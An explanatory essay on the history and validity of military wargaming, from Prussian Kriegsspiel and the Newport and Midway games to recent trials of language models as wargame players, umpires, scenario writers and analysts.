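# What the record of military wargaming says about trusting AI-driven strategic simulations

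## What a wargame is and where language models now take part

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and then deal with the results. Fixed rules or a human umpire, also called an adjudicator, determine those results. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to teach officers and to test plans before carrying them out. Some games gave accurate warning of what came, while others left commanders confident in plans that failed. In the past few years, designers have started to hand parts of the game to language models, which are AI systems trained on text. These models can take a role, argue, decide and summarize in ordinary language. How far anyone should trust a game's outcome depends a good deal on which parts the model handles.

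### One turn

In 1876 the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois published a worked example that still shows well how a wargame works. Schuurman (2019) retells it in *A Game of Contexts*, a history of Prussian wargaming in the 1870s.

It opens with a scenario set on 1 August of an unnamed year. A West Division has pushed a weaker East Division back to Leipzig, and their outposts face each other along the river Elster. A West detachment holds the nearby town of Zwenkau. Each side receives troops and a mission. The East detachment has two battalions of infantry, two squadrons of cavalry and a battery of guns, and must guard its division's left flank and find out what is happening around Zwenkau. The West detachment must support an attack on Leipzig at nine the next morning by advancing along the right bank of the river Pleiße.

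The teams sit in separate rooms. In modern terms, Blue is the side of whoever commissioned the game and Red is the opponent. Say East is Blue. Blue's commander writes an order, perhaps to send the cavalry towards Zwenkau at dawn, and Red's commander writes one too. Both orders go to the umpire, who keeps the general map, measures how far each unit gets and decides when the two sides come within sight of each other. If they fight, the umpire decides who gives way and what the losses are. Blue then has to write its next order for the new situation, perhaps with half its cavalry gone. After the last turn, the umpire holds a debrief to explain the rulings and review the players' choices. In his own commentary, Verdy often remarks that a commander did one thing and should have done another.

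NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reduces a wargame to three elements: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. The friction usually comes from a live opponent, but it can also come from scarce resources, patchy information or "injects", which are events that the organizers introduce during the game. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame differently but also centres on players' decisions, with events that "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players".

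### Neighbouring methods

That loop from decision to consequence and back separates a wargame from several things that look like it.

A computer simulation runs a model of forces forward through time. It often supplies the rulings in a wargame, but it has no players. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that when an automated system makes the decisions, the result is "computer or simulation-assisted analysis and not a wargame". Under this definition, software that runs the same campaign thousands of times is a wargame only if human decisions drive it.

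Read literally, this definition rules out any game with language models on every side. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, concede this and suggest the term "simulated wargame", but mostly leave the issue there. Others use "wargame" without qualification, as League and Dawson (2026) do in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, where AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. Common usage has probably settled the matter, but there is a reason for the strict definition. People run analytical wargames largely to learn what other people decide under pressure. They can learn that from a game without people only if the models decide much as people would, which is a separate and open question.

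A field exercise puts real troops and equipment on real ground. Its organizers mostly want to know how well participants follow their training, plans and procedures, whereas the organizers of a wargame invite players to depart from all three and see what happens. The boundary is loose, as the UK Ministry of Defence counts the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars, which were exercises with real ships, as "live wargames".

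Tabletop exercises are harder to classify, because some are wargames and others are only meetings. Participants talk through a scenario, often with light rules. The British handbook uses a test from Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University, who excludes discussions with "no causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences to actions". If a group says how it would handle a cyberattack and the facilitator moves to the next slide whatever the answer was, the group's decision has changed nothing and the exercise is not a wargame. It becomes one if the facilitator rules that the group waited too long and has lost its backups, and play continues without them. The handbooks call this loosest kind of wargame a seminar game.

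Both handbooks also state that a wargame does not forecast what will happen or how likely it is. One run follows a single path through the players' choices and any chance events the rules allow. The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, though several games with different players and starting conditions support firmer conclusions.

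### What the games are for

Wargames serve two broad purposes. A learning game gives its players practice making decisions. An analytic game gives its sponsor information, either by exploring a problem that nobody yet understands or by testing a hypothesis or a plan. Most games do some of each, but Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Naval War College's 1966 wargaming manual, advised designers to choose one as the main aim.

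The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit did both between 1942 and 1945. Its staff gamed night attacks on convoys to work out how a U-boat might best approach. The games led them to theorize that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships, which proved correct. The unit also ran courses for officers about to start escort duty. Players acting as escort commanders viewed the game through a screen that restricted what they could see, because a real commander at sea would know little of the whole battle.

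How freely an umpire can adjust results depends on the game's purpose. In a training game, the organizers may nudge results towards the average so that the planned lesson comes up. The British handbook warns that this is harmful in analysis, because it can hide how badly a plan fares when luck is bad.

### From tables and dice to the umpire's judgment

Umpires decide outcomes in three main ways. In rigid adjudication, they apply fixed rules and data. In free adjudication, they use their professional judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, they start from the rules but can modify or overrule them. Matrix games commonly use a consensual method, in which players argue for and against the success of a proposed action and the group agrees on how likely it is.

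The Prussian army tried most of this range in the nineteenth century with its Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). Georg Leopold von Reiswitz built the version the army took up in 1812, with a board of terrain squares, pieces for the troops and an umpire who could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 his son replaced the board with a topographical map and added dice and combat tables. The umpire settled fights by rolling the dice and finding the result in the tables for the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain. Adoption was uneven. Schuurman relates that the commander of one infantry regiment prized his set almost as highly as the regimental flag, until a game ended in a drunken brawl and the regiment gave it up.

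By 1873 Klemens Meckel, a lieutenant and veteran of the war with France, was complaining that the calculations were slow, that the rules kept experienced umpires from using what they knew and, worse, that the results could be wrong. He imagined three Red platoons attacking across open ground against two Blue platoons in a good defensive position, and losing a third of their men on the way. The traditional rules then treat the fight as two platoons against two and give Red a decent chance of winning, although real soldiers would have lost heart long before they arrived. Meckel wanted the umpire to reassess the situation after each round of fire and lower Red's odds as its morale fell. This is close to what the handbooks now call semi-rigid adjudication. His method was more realistic but apparently even slower.

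Three years later, Verdy responded by throwing out the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. Instead, the umpire made the decisions and explained them afterwards. Verdy did not present this as revolutionary, since his own wargame club had been playing in a similar way for nearly twenty years, and Meckel had already noticed players "emancipating themselves from the rules". Most later German wargames followed this free pattern.

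Writers of the time saw clearly that free play needed very good umpires. Some thought it suitable for the General Staff and recommended the rigid game for ordinary regiments. Free rulings were also harder to check. Anyone can check a rigid ruling against the table, and can then argue that the table is wrong, as Meckel did. Only the umpire knows the reasons for a free ruling until the debrief, and even then an outsider has only the umpire's word for them.

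### Four jobs for a language model

Matlin (2026) writes in *Position* that language models are attractive for wargaming because they can act as players, generate scenario branches, umpire ambiguous actions and summarize lessons from the game record.

By 2024, Hogan and Brennen had built Snow Globe, a system that could do all four jobs. A model acting as a player receives the story so far, a short description of its character, and a question about what it does next. Another model, acting as umpire, collects the players' plans and is told to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the coming month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the umpire add riots and other events that no player had ordered. The same model can draft the opening situation and, after the game, answer questions about it, such as whether anyone consulted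 a lawyer. A human can take over any of the roles. Because the umpire decides what happens without a table or dice, this is free Kriegsspiel.

Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article from a wargaming practitioner's site, says that two years later much of this is routine for those who have put the time in. It describes the models' play on the Red side as decent but not perfect.

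The most ambitious plans use language models as players. Johns Hopkins APL, a US university laboratory that does much defence research, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. One of the lab's tools, GenWar TTX, puts senior commanders and officials into a tabletop exercise with AI agents that act as their advisers or as enemy leaders. Its lead, Edward White, spoke of running potentially hundreds of games in a few days and looking for patterns. Interviewed for AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the lab's staff were more cautious. They planned to try models as both Blue and Red in early 2026. Kevin Mather, who leads the effort, thought it hard to get a model to imitate an adversary as the lab's own staff do when they play Red, and harder still to get one to replicate the adversary itself.

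The US Air Force wants models on both sides as well. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a talk on 30 November 2026 by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis. Niewood said that the tools the Air Force uses to explore Blue's options apply equally well to Red, and that AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help bring the fog of war into games. A year earlier, the service had asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and can play against each other, against humans or alongside them. These are still plans. David Deptula, a retired general who took part in the discussion, thought such simulation would be especially useful for China, because it has fought no major regional war recently that the United States could observe. That is a fair reason to want a simulated Chinese commander,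 but it also leaves little recent behaviour to check one against.

The most informative recent trial of language models as umpires is "Frontlines of Rasputitsa", which NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran on 28 November 2025. It also tested the models at helping players, running a faction and generating scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played an entire game alone and produced a coherent narrative with "critical procedural failures". A reader who sees only the narrative of such a game may have no way of noticing that the umpire skipped a rule. In the second phase, humans played with AI support, and the AI taught the rules well but was weak at applying them accurately. Before the third, the designers rewrote the rules in structured formats, and compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly. The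 centre gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how much was left to fix.

GenWar Sim, the second tool at Johns Hopkins APL, uses a language model to translate a player's plain-English description of an action into instructions for an established military simulation built on physics-based models. The simulation then works out what happens. Results come back in about a minute, while traditional modelling studies take months, though Kelly Diaz, the lab's program manager, told AFCEA that the long studies work at a very different level of detail. In Prussian terms, this is rigid umpiring again, because the language model passes on the orders but doesn't decide the outcome. This makes the ruling easier to trace, but it also adds a new source of error, since the language model can mistranslate an order and the simulation can then correctly calculate the result of an action the player never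 ordered.

Scenario writing gets less publicity, perhaps because it happens before the players arrive. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (March 2025) describes a tool that automates much of the work of designing, setting up and running a game. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) presents related research sponsored by the US Army. According to Turn Zero, the larger change is in scale. A human game is expensive, so a sponsor usually gets one or two runs, while a team with AI agents can vary the starting conditions and run the game thousands of times before any person plays.

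The analyst studies the data a game produces. The US Marine Corps scheduled an online tournament called "Mindgame" from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members and defence civilians fight an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that players will also get a review tool with a language model, which they can question about the data from their own games to find their strengths and weaknesses. The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent on computational game theory, and the Marine Corps announcement does not describe it as a language model. News of "AI in wargames" often fails to distinguish the two kinds of system, although we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

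### Central Command and the strikes on Iran

The public knows least about the use closest to actual combat. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic.

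Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir. Maven's core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards, none of which is wargaming. Claude seems to have been an add-on that helped other components work together and gave operators a simpler way to use them.

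"Simulating battle scenarios" could therefore mean a game with opposing players and an umpire, or a staff officer asking Claude how an Iranian commander might respond to a strike. Neither Olson nor Defense One reports who or what played Iran, how the outcomes were decided, or whether a commander changed a plan because of them.

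## What it means for a wargame to be right, and how often they are

If a language model did play Iran for Central Command, people will ask whether it got Iran right. People ask the same question about every wargame that precedes a real war, but the question is vague because "the game was right" can mean at least four things.

People can mean four things when they call a wargame right. The first is that its outcome matched the real one, as when Blue won the game and then won the war. The second is that the opponent's decisions matched, as when Red's players attacked from the north and so did the real enemy, regardless of the result. The third is that the game exposed a possibility nobody on the staff had considered. This doesn't require a forecast, since a possibility can be worth preparing for even if it never happens. The fourth is that playing improved the players' judgment, so that an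 officer who has played twenty games decides better in a battle that resembles none of them.

A game can easily be right in one of these ways and wrong in another. If a Red player guesses the enemy's plan exactly but the umpire's tables overrate the enemy's artillery, the game gets the decisions right and the outcome wrong. The claims also need different evidence. Showing that a game exposed a new possibility requires a record of what the staff had thought of before they played, which hardly anyone seems to keep. Showing that games improve judgment would require comparing officers who played with similar officers who didn't.

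Validating a game means showing that it is accurate enough for a named use, so the use has to be specified first. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) separates games that train from games that educate. Training assumes there is a correct answer, so the causes and effects in the rules have to be right or the players will learn the wrong drill. In education, it matters more that the players face real opponents with interests of their own. Murphy gives the example of James Lacey's class at the Marine Corps War College, where students played a commercial game about the Peloponnesian War. They soon found that neither side had the resources for everything it wanted, a lesson the game could teach without being able to forecast anything.

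Games that inform decisions are harder to get right. Peter Perla, who wrote a classic book on wargaming, borrows the notions of internal and external validity from social science. Internal validity is how well an instrument measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is how well a result carries over beyond the study that produced it. Perla thinks that improving one can weaken the other. Detailed combat models and experienced commanders give a better picture of a particular situation, but the result then depends on those models and commanders.

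Perla also separates validity from reliability, which is the tendency of repeated plays to come out alike. If a series of games, such as RAND's on the Baltic states, keeps ending the same way, the reason may be the real balance of forces, or it may be that the games share assumptions.

### False confidence

Perla's paper appears in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts. The group's starting hypothesis was that the opposite of a valid and useful game is "a wargame that appears valid and deceives the decision maker" into poor decisions, rather than a useless game. This seems right, because a game that looks sound can change a war plan for the worse, while an obviously useless one only wastes a few days.

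The working group was mainly concerned with deliberate deception. False confidence is broader and occurs whenever a game increases belief in a plan or forecast although the game's design gives no good reason for the increase. It can arise without anyone intending it, and even when the plan succeeds. A commander who trusts a plan because a friendly umpire let Blue win has false confidence even if the enemy then collapses for an unrelated reason.

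The group's definition of validity doesn't exclude such games. It requires suitable objectives, play that follows the design, honest reporting, and a sponsor who accepts the game as valid. A game can meet all four conditions and still be based on wrong numbers, and a deceptive game succeeds by getting the sponsor to accept it. The group did call its definitions "necessary but insufficient".

Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the group, lists warning signs that are probably more useful. The signs are that the sponsor or the players are under career pressure or think they already know the answer, that the game is run only once, and that people with a stake in the result sit on the umpiring team or do the only analysis.

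Norman Friedman gave an example in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a discussion among historians of the US Naval War College's games. He said that William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used gaming data to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty had given the United States a bad deal. To get that result, Sims had credited British guns with hitting much harder than they did. With the correct numbers, the American fleet came out rather better than the British one.

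Past success can also create false confidence in wargames. According to *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, an article from the maritime security forum CIMSEC, Japanese naval leaders credited wargames for their victory over Russia in 1905. Between the world wars, their officers came to treat insights from games as evidence for their plans.

Fine detail has a similar effect. John Hanley, another member of the working group, passes on a rule of thumb for estimating the error in a large combat simulation: take the square root of how many variables it has, then multiply by how far off a typical one is. With 5,000 variables, each off by about 10 percent, that is 0.1 × √5,000, so the answer is good only to within a factor of about seven. The rule is crude, since it treats the errors as independent and equally important. But when a simulation reports losses to the last tank, readers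 can't see that the error might be that large, and Hanley says analysts rarely estimate it.

### "Wargames do not predict, so they cannot be wrong"

The handbooks rightly warn that a wargame is not a forecast. But this warning can lead to the bad argument that a wargame cannot be wrong because it makes no predictions and only predictions can be wrong.

The first premise holds for a single play and its final result. Hanley compares it to baseball, where you can't predict the score of the next game from the last one. But a wargame contains many smaller claims. Whenever an umpire rules on a move, the ruling implies a conditional forecast, such as that if Blue sends its cavalry down this road at dawn, it will meet Red's outposts and lose half its strength. The designer who wrote the combat tables made hundreds of such claims before play began. Wargamers also readily talk of prediction when a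 game turns out to be right. Hanley writes that gaming "has demonstrated predictive value", and cites a Pentagon game that anticipated the Tet offensive in Vietnam.

A wargame can be invalid. It can leave out an actor who would decide the outcome, deny the players a choice they would really have, or give them information no commander would get. Hanley lists questions about such flaws as tests of validity, and a reviewer can check a game for most of them before any war breaks out. A particular play can also be invalid, however good the design, if players throw the game or umpires ignore its rules. Murphy argues, against common opinion in the field, that games can test hypotheses. If they can, some results must count against the hypothesis being tested.

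The argument would also rule out the famous successes, because if no war could show a game to be wrong, none could show it to be right either.

The most useful warnings from wargames are among the hardest to score in practice, because one can check a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If a staff drops a plan after it fails in a game, nobody finds out whether it would have failed in war.

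### Scoring one game

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of the first days of such an invasion. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with events as the real war entered its fifth day. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine.

The main Russian axes of advance in the game were much the same as the real army's. In the game, one Russian army bypassed Kharkiv to the north and headed for the bend of the Dnieper, while another closed on the city itself. A third moved south from Belarus on both sides of the Dnieper, and the breakout from Crimea was the fastest advance.

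The game also anticipated that Russia would hold back most of its firepower at first, a choice that surprised many Western observers. The Russian side in the game used only a fraction of its missiles and artillery because it hoped for a quick surrender. It even spared Ukraine's four regional headquarters so that they could pass on the order to give up. The number of strikes in the game's first 24 hours almost exactly matched the real figure.

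The game was most wrong about the air war. By its third day, Russia had virtually wiped out Ukraine's air force while losing 30 to 40 aircraft of its own. On the fifth day of the real war, Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day, and its air defences still worked. The Russian players also bombed before advancing, whereas the real army did both at once. The Ukrainian players pulled most of their troops in the Donbas back to the Dnieper and lost at least six battalions on the way. The real Ukrainian army held much of the Donbas line for well over a year, although Lacey and colleagues thought they saw signs of a similar retreat in the news.

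In the air war, the game clearly got Russia's choice of targets wrong. The umpire's rulings implied that early strikes aimed at Ukraine's air force and air defences would largely destroy both within days. Russia actually spread its strikes over many kinds of target, so the war didn't test that forecast. The game may also have overrated Russian missiles, but the first days of the war aren't enough to tell.

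The same error makes the game's most accurate-looking prediction somewhat less impressive. When the game ended, Russian columns were roughly where the real ones were on day five. But a main cause of their advance in the game was days of bombing and command of the air, and the real columns had neither. The game's timetable also contributed to the match. Russia's players wanted to bomb for longer and launched the ground attack when they did only because the game was running out of time.

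How accurate a wargame appears also depends on who judges it and when. Lacey and two colleagues judged a game they had taken part in, and their standard was generous. They wrote that almost everything in the war so far had taken place in the game "or was discussed at length among the players". By that standard, a game gets credit for moves that its players considered and rejected. The timing also helped, because they were writing on day five of the war. The game had stopped with Russia preparing to renew its advance, and they expected the real army to do the same "with grim determination". About five weeks later, it had left the whole of northern Ukraine. Lacey and colleagues did warn that one must be very careful when using a wargame to predict.

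The game made no forecast of the war's outcome. It predicted the opponent's decisions well, with one serious error. It was probably most useful for showing that Russia might hold back its fire, which few people outside the game expected. The only evidence that it improved the players' judgment is their own report that little in the war surprised them.

Writing for the Modern War Institute (2022) about a month later, the same three called their first game "remarkably prescient" and said that its results gave them the confidence to look further ahead. Turns in the first game each covered a single day. The new game covered a year in three-month turns, and its umpires had to make much broader rulings. The first game's accuracy was therefore weak evidence that the second would be accurate.

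The second game's designers had assumed that Russia would gradually wear Ukraine down and occupy the country, but they soon concluded from play that it lacked the strength. They also concluded, correctly, that Russia would take neither Kyiv nor Odesa. But the game ended with Ukraine "still incapable of retaking lost territory", and all the teams predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two sides negotiated. In September 2022, Ukraine retook most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region, and in November it retook the city of Kherson. The front then moved very little for a long time, so the game would have looked more accurate a year later than it did that autumn.

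### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

A success rate can't be calculated from one game. Someone would have to list games without regard to how they turned out and then score them all, and no one seems to have done it. Instead, people cite individual stories. Hanley's examples of predictive value run from the Russo-Japanese War through Tet to a February 1990 game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq invaded that August. The list is fair evidence that games can anticipate events, but it includes only successes, so it can't tell us how often they do.

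People remember only some of the wargames that staffs play. Many games stay secret, and many concern wars that never happened, so nobody can score them against events. Of the rest, people write about the games that matched events but not the ones that were vaguely off. Famous failures are also remembered, but mostly because they make good cautionary tales.

Playing many games also makes it more likely that some will match a later war by chance. Suppose planners play fifty games of a possible war, and the Red players choose among ten plans more or less at random. If the war comes and the enemy uses one of the ten, about five of the games will have had the right plan, and the people who played in those five will remember it. The Hoover Institution's wargaming archive may eventually provide a better sample. The institution has collected more than 3,000 items for it and put 600 or 700 of them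 online, including many of the Naval War College's games from about 1885 to 1945.

### Nimitz and the Newport games

The best-known testimonial in wargaming is about those games, and it comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet against Japan. In 1960 he told students at the college in Newport that officers had played out the war there in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The familiar version of the quotation makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the remark part of a myth. Jon Scott Logel, who works in the college's wargaming department, said in the Hoover discussion that the quotation got its present form in 1962, through letters between the college and Nimitz, who had retired.

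Historians of the games name many other surprises. Friedman said that American naval intelligence was "appallingly bad". The designers didn't know what Japanese torpedoes could do and had to guess at the armour on enemy decks. Their damage rules left out lucky hits, so HMS Hood, which blew up in battle in 1941, would have survived in a Newport game. Americans played the Japanese side, and Friedman said they "played as Americans". They also expected to fight Japan alone, and didn't see an attack on the Philippines as part of a larger drive against the European colonies. Hanley adds that the games also missed radar and the atomic bomb.

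Faults in American torpedoes were another surprise. Powers, in the *International Journal of Naval History*, notes that prewar exercises failed to reveal these faults, which showed up in the live weapons early in the war. A game can't reveal them either if its rules assume that torpedoes work.

Friedman nonetheless repeated Nimitz's claim about the kamikaze in the same discussion, and the two can be reconciled. Night torpedo attacks were common in the games, so an officer who met one in the Solomons had met the idea before, but the games lacked the torpedo's true performance. They seem to have covered most kinds of event and got many of the magnitudes wrong. This fits Nimitz's wording, which is about surprise. If enough people play a war in enough different ways, little that happens will be new to them, but the same breadth means that the games ruled out very little. Nimitz's remark is quite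 strong evidence that the games exposed possibilities, but it gives almost no support to the idea that they forecast the outcome.

The college's clearest success was a warning about the Navy's plan for a war with Japan. Until 1933, the plan was to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve Manila. In that year's "Big Game", which the whole class played, the American fleet won its battle as usual, but most of its battleships were damaged below the waterline. Captain Van Auken, the college's evaluator, pointed out that the southern Philippines had no floating dry docks, so the damaged ships would sink at their anchorages while the Japanese went home for repairs. Logel describes his report as a side-by-side comparison of the routes, scouting and losses in the games from 1928 to 1933.

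The report reached the Chief of Naval Operations, who, by Friedman's account, changed the plan to a step-by-step advance, roughly the one the Navy carried out ten years later. Van Auken had forecast that if the fleet went straight to Manila, it would win the battle and then lose the ships. The Navy never tried this, so nobody can be certain he was right. The case for believing him rests on his reasoning about docks and pumps, which anyone could follow and check.

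Friedman and the Hoover essay both stress how much the games helped the players. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) argues that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's transformation between the wars. Both sides in the games had many aircraft, so officers who had never flown learned what aircraft could do. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist, later commanded carriers at Midway.

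For comparison, Friedman notes in another essay for the Hoover Institution that students at the British naval college in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and that the Royal Navy's record in the air was mostly undistinguished. This is about the closest the history comes to a control group, but the comparison is weak. The Royal Air Force ran British naval aviation for most of those years, which may explain that record as much as the lack of games does. Also, the officers the US Navy sent to Newport were often the ones it expected to promote.

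### Role-play against expert forecasts

Researchers have run controlled experiments on one of the four claims, the forecast of an opponent's decisions. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether people who act out a conflict predict its outcome better than people who think about it.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real disputes that few people would recognize, including a strike by nurses, a quarrel among managers over investment in a steel plant, and a fight over revenue between American football players and team owners. Each came with a short description and a list of possible decisions. A forecast counted as accurate if it picked the decision that was actually made.

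Green compared three methods. In the first, people with no special knowledge, mostly students, read the description and chose. In the second, game theorists did the same by whatever methods they liked. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent usable forecasts. In the third, other students each took a single role, met the other parties and argued it out, usually for an hour or less. The group's decision was its forecast. The role-players were right 64 percent of the time and the game theorists 37 percent. The unaided readers were right 28 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

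Critics suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better than the ones Green had used. So Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves written about, and dropped one earlier case in which the parties never dealt with each other. The combined results, as percentages of accurate forecasts, were:

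| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists against the Dutch government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
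| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players were the most accurate in all eight conflicts. The game theorists were right more often on the new conflicts (39 percent) than on the older five (26 percent), but so were the unaided novices, and the role-players' accuracy stayed about the same. More experience with game theory didn't help, and neither did more time on the task. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to predict these results, and they expected the game theorists to do better, with a median answer of 50 percent against 40 percent for the role-players.

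Experts other than game theorists also forecast poorly. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. This is a reason to distrust any "wargame" that consists of a panel of experts saying what the enemy would do. Perla attributes the advantage of games to the fact that players have to react, rather than say how they would react.

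Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample and that nobody can show they are typical. The game theorists seem not to have built formal models, so the study tested game theorists more than game theory. For most of the conflicts, Green or a colleague drew up the list of options after the dispute was over, which guaranteed that the real decision was on it, whereas a staff gaming a future crisis can't be sure that its list includes the decision that will be made.

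These results have also had little independent checking. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the first study's design favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage is probably larger. But Armstrong had supplied four of the six original conflicts and their role-play results, so his assessment was not independent.

These experiments also differ greatly from wargames. The role-plays had no umpire and no battles, and only the dispute over the Euphrates was between states. The experiments support only the part of a wargame in which people in opposing roles respond to each other. Even there, a single role-play was wrong 38 percent of the time. When Green took the most common answer from the ten or more groups that played each conflict, it was right in seven cases out of eight. The most common answer among the game theorists was right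 in three. Military sponsors usually pay for one or two runs, which is too few to use this method.

### Convoys and quick feedback

Green could score the role-plays at once because the disputes were already over. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, in Liverpool, had to wait a short time for its answers. It had a theory that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships, which crews could test at sea. If the theory was right, escorts should look for the submarine close to the convoy, and a search far out in the dark would find nothing. The unit designed a search based on this theory, named it Raspberry, and taught it on its courses.

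Convoys crossed constantly, so the people who wrote the game's rules kept receiving reports of real attacks. At Newport, by contrast, a wrong assumption about torpedoes could last from one class to the next for twenty years, because nothing happened at sea to correct it. Hanley cites comparisons by Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, in which data from structured exercises and data from combat differ by factors of three, five, seven or more. In peacetime, even a careful designer has little way of knowing which numbers are off by that much. Newport did adjust once the war began, and surviving game papers show ships crossed out of the order of battle after the enemy sank them.

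The Liverpool unit also fits most of Downes-Martin's description of games that made a difference. The players faced real death and destruction, the staff repeated and refined the games, and people could see the link between the game and the world. It is harder to say how many ships the games saved, because better radar, more aircraft, more escorts and broken German codes all arrived in the same years, and the Navy never sent out untrained escorts for comparison. The fast feedback does support the narrower claim that the staff were right about where the U-boats were.

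## Who rules on the outcome: umpires, free opponents and AI judges

The staff in Liverpool had good reason to trust their rulings, because escort crews kept testing them at sea. Most umpires' rulings are never tested this way. If an umpire rules that a bombing raid sank two carriers, the carriers are gone for the rest of the game, whether or not such a raid could really have sunk them.

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, calls umpires "dominant players" and thinks it a mistake to treat them as impartial controllers. The umpire decides what each player's move achieves and how much of the result each side sees, and everyone's next decision starts from there. Umpires also have no opponent to exploit a foolish ruling, whereas Red has every reason to exploit a foolish assumption by Blue. Downes-Martin recommends studying the umpires' behaviour after the game in the same way as the players'.

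Downes-Martin thinks the usual methods of umpiring fail mainly on new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear war. An umpire can use tables and experience to rule on a fight between two infantry companies. But there is hardly any experience of what a single nuclear strike does to an enemy government's will to fight, so a ruling on that is little more than the umpire's opinion. The sponsor then reads the final report and takes that opinion for a finding of the game.

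### Letting Red win

Umpires can also decide what Red may do. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise that Blue must be able to lose and that Red must be able to defeat whatever idea the game is about. They would put the sponsor on the Red team and never let a sponsor play Blue or umpire.

Suppose a staff thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its plan is sound, and that against a free Red, a sound plan wins 80 percent of games and an unsound one wins 30 percent. If Blue wins, the staff should now be about 73 percent confident in the plan (0.40 out of 0.55). If the umpires make sure that Blue wins, the staff should still be at 50 percent, because an unsound plan would have won too.

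Umpires can have the same effect without changing any results if they forbid Red from surprising Blue. A war plan consists largely of beliefs about what the enemy will do. If Red has to act as Blue expects, the game can test whether Blue's staff can carry out the plan, which is useful in a rehearsal, but not whether those beliefs are true.

### Nine hits aboard the *Yamato*

From 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the battle of Midway, Japanese commanders rehearsed the operation in a tabletop wargame aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who wanted the operation to go ahead, hosted the game. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran it and was also the chief umpire, so Yamamoto's direct subordinate had the final say on how the plan fared.

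In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), curator Rob Doane retells the best-known incident. The officer playing the American side sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled the dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki thought this ridiculous and cut the nine hits to three, so the *Akagi* stayed afloat. The *Kaga* still sank, but it was back for a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships on the first day.

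In the familiar account of Japan's wargame before Midway, an umpire dismissed an accurate warning. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did "exactly what Nimitz did", but the umpire declared it "impossible" and restored the lost Japanese ships. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote the battle history *Shattered Sword*, call the whole game "four days of scripted silliness".

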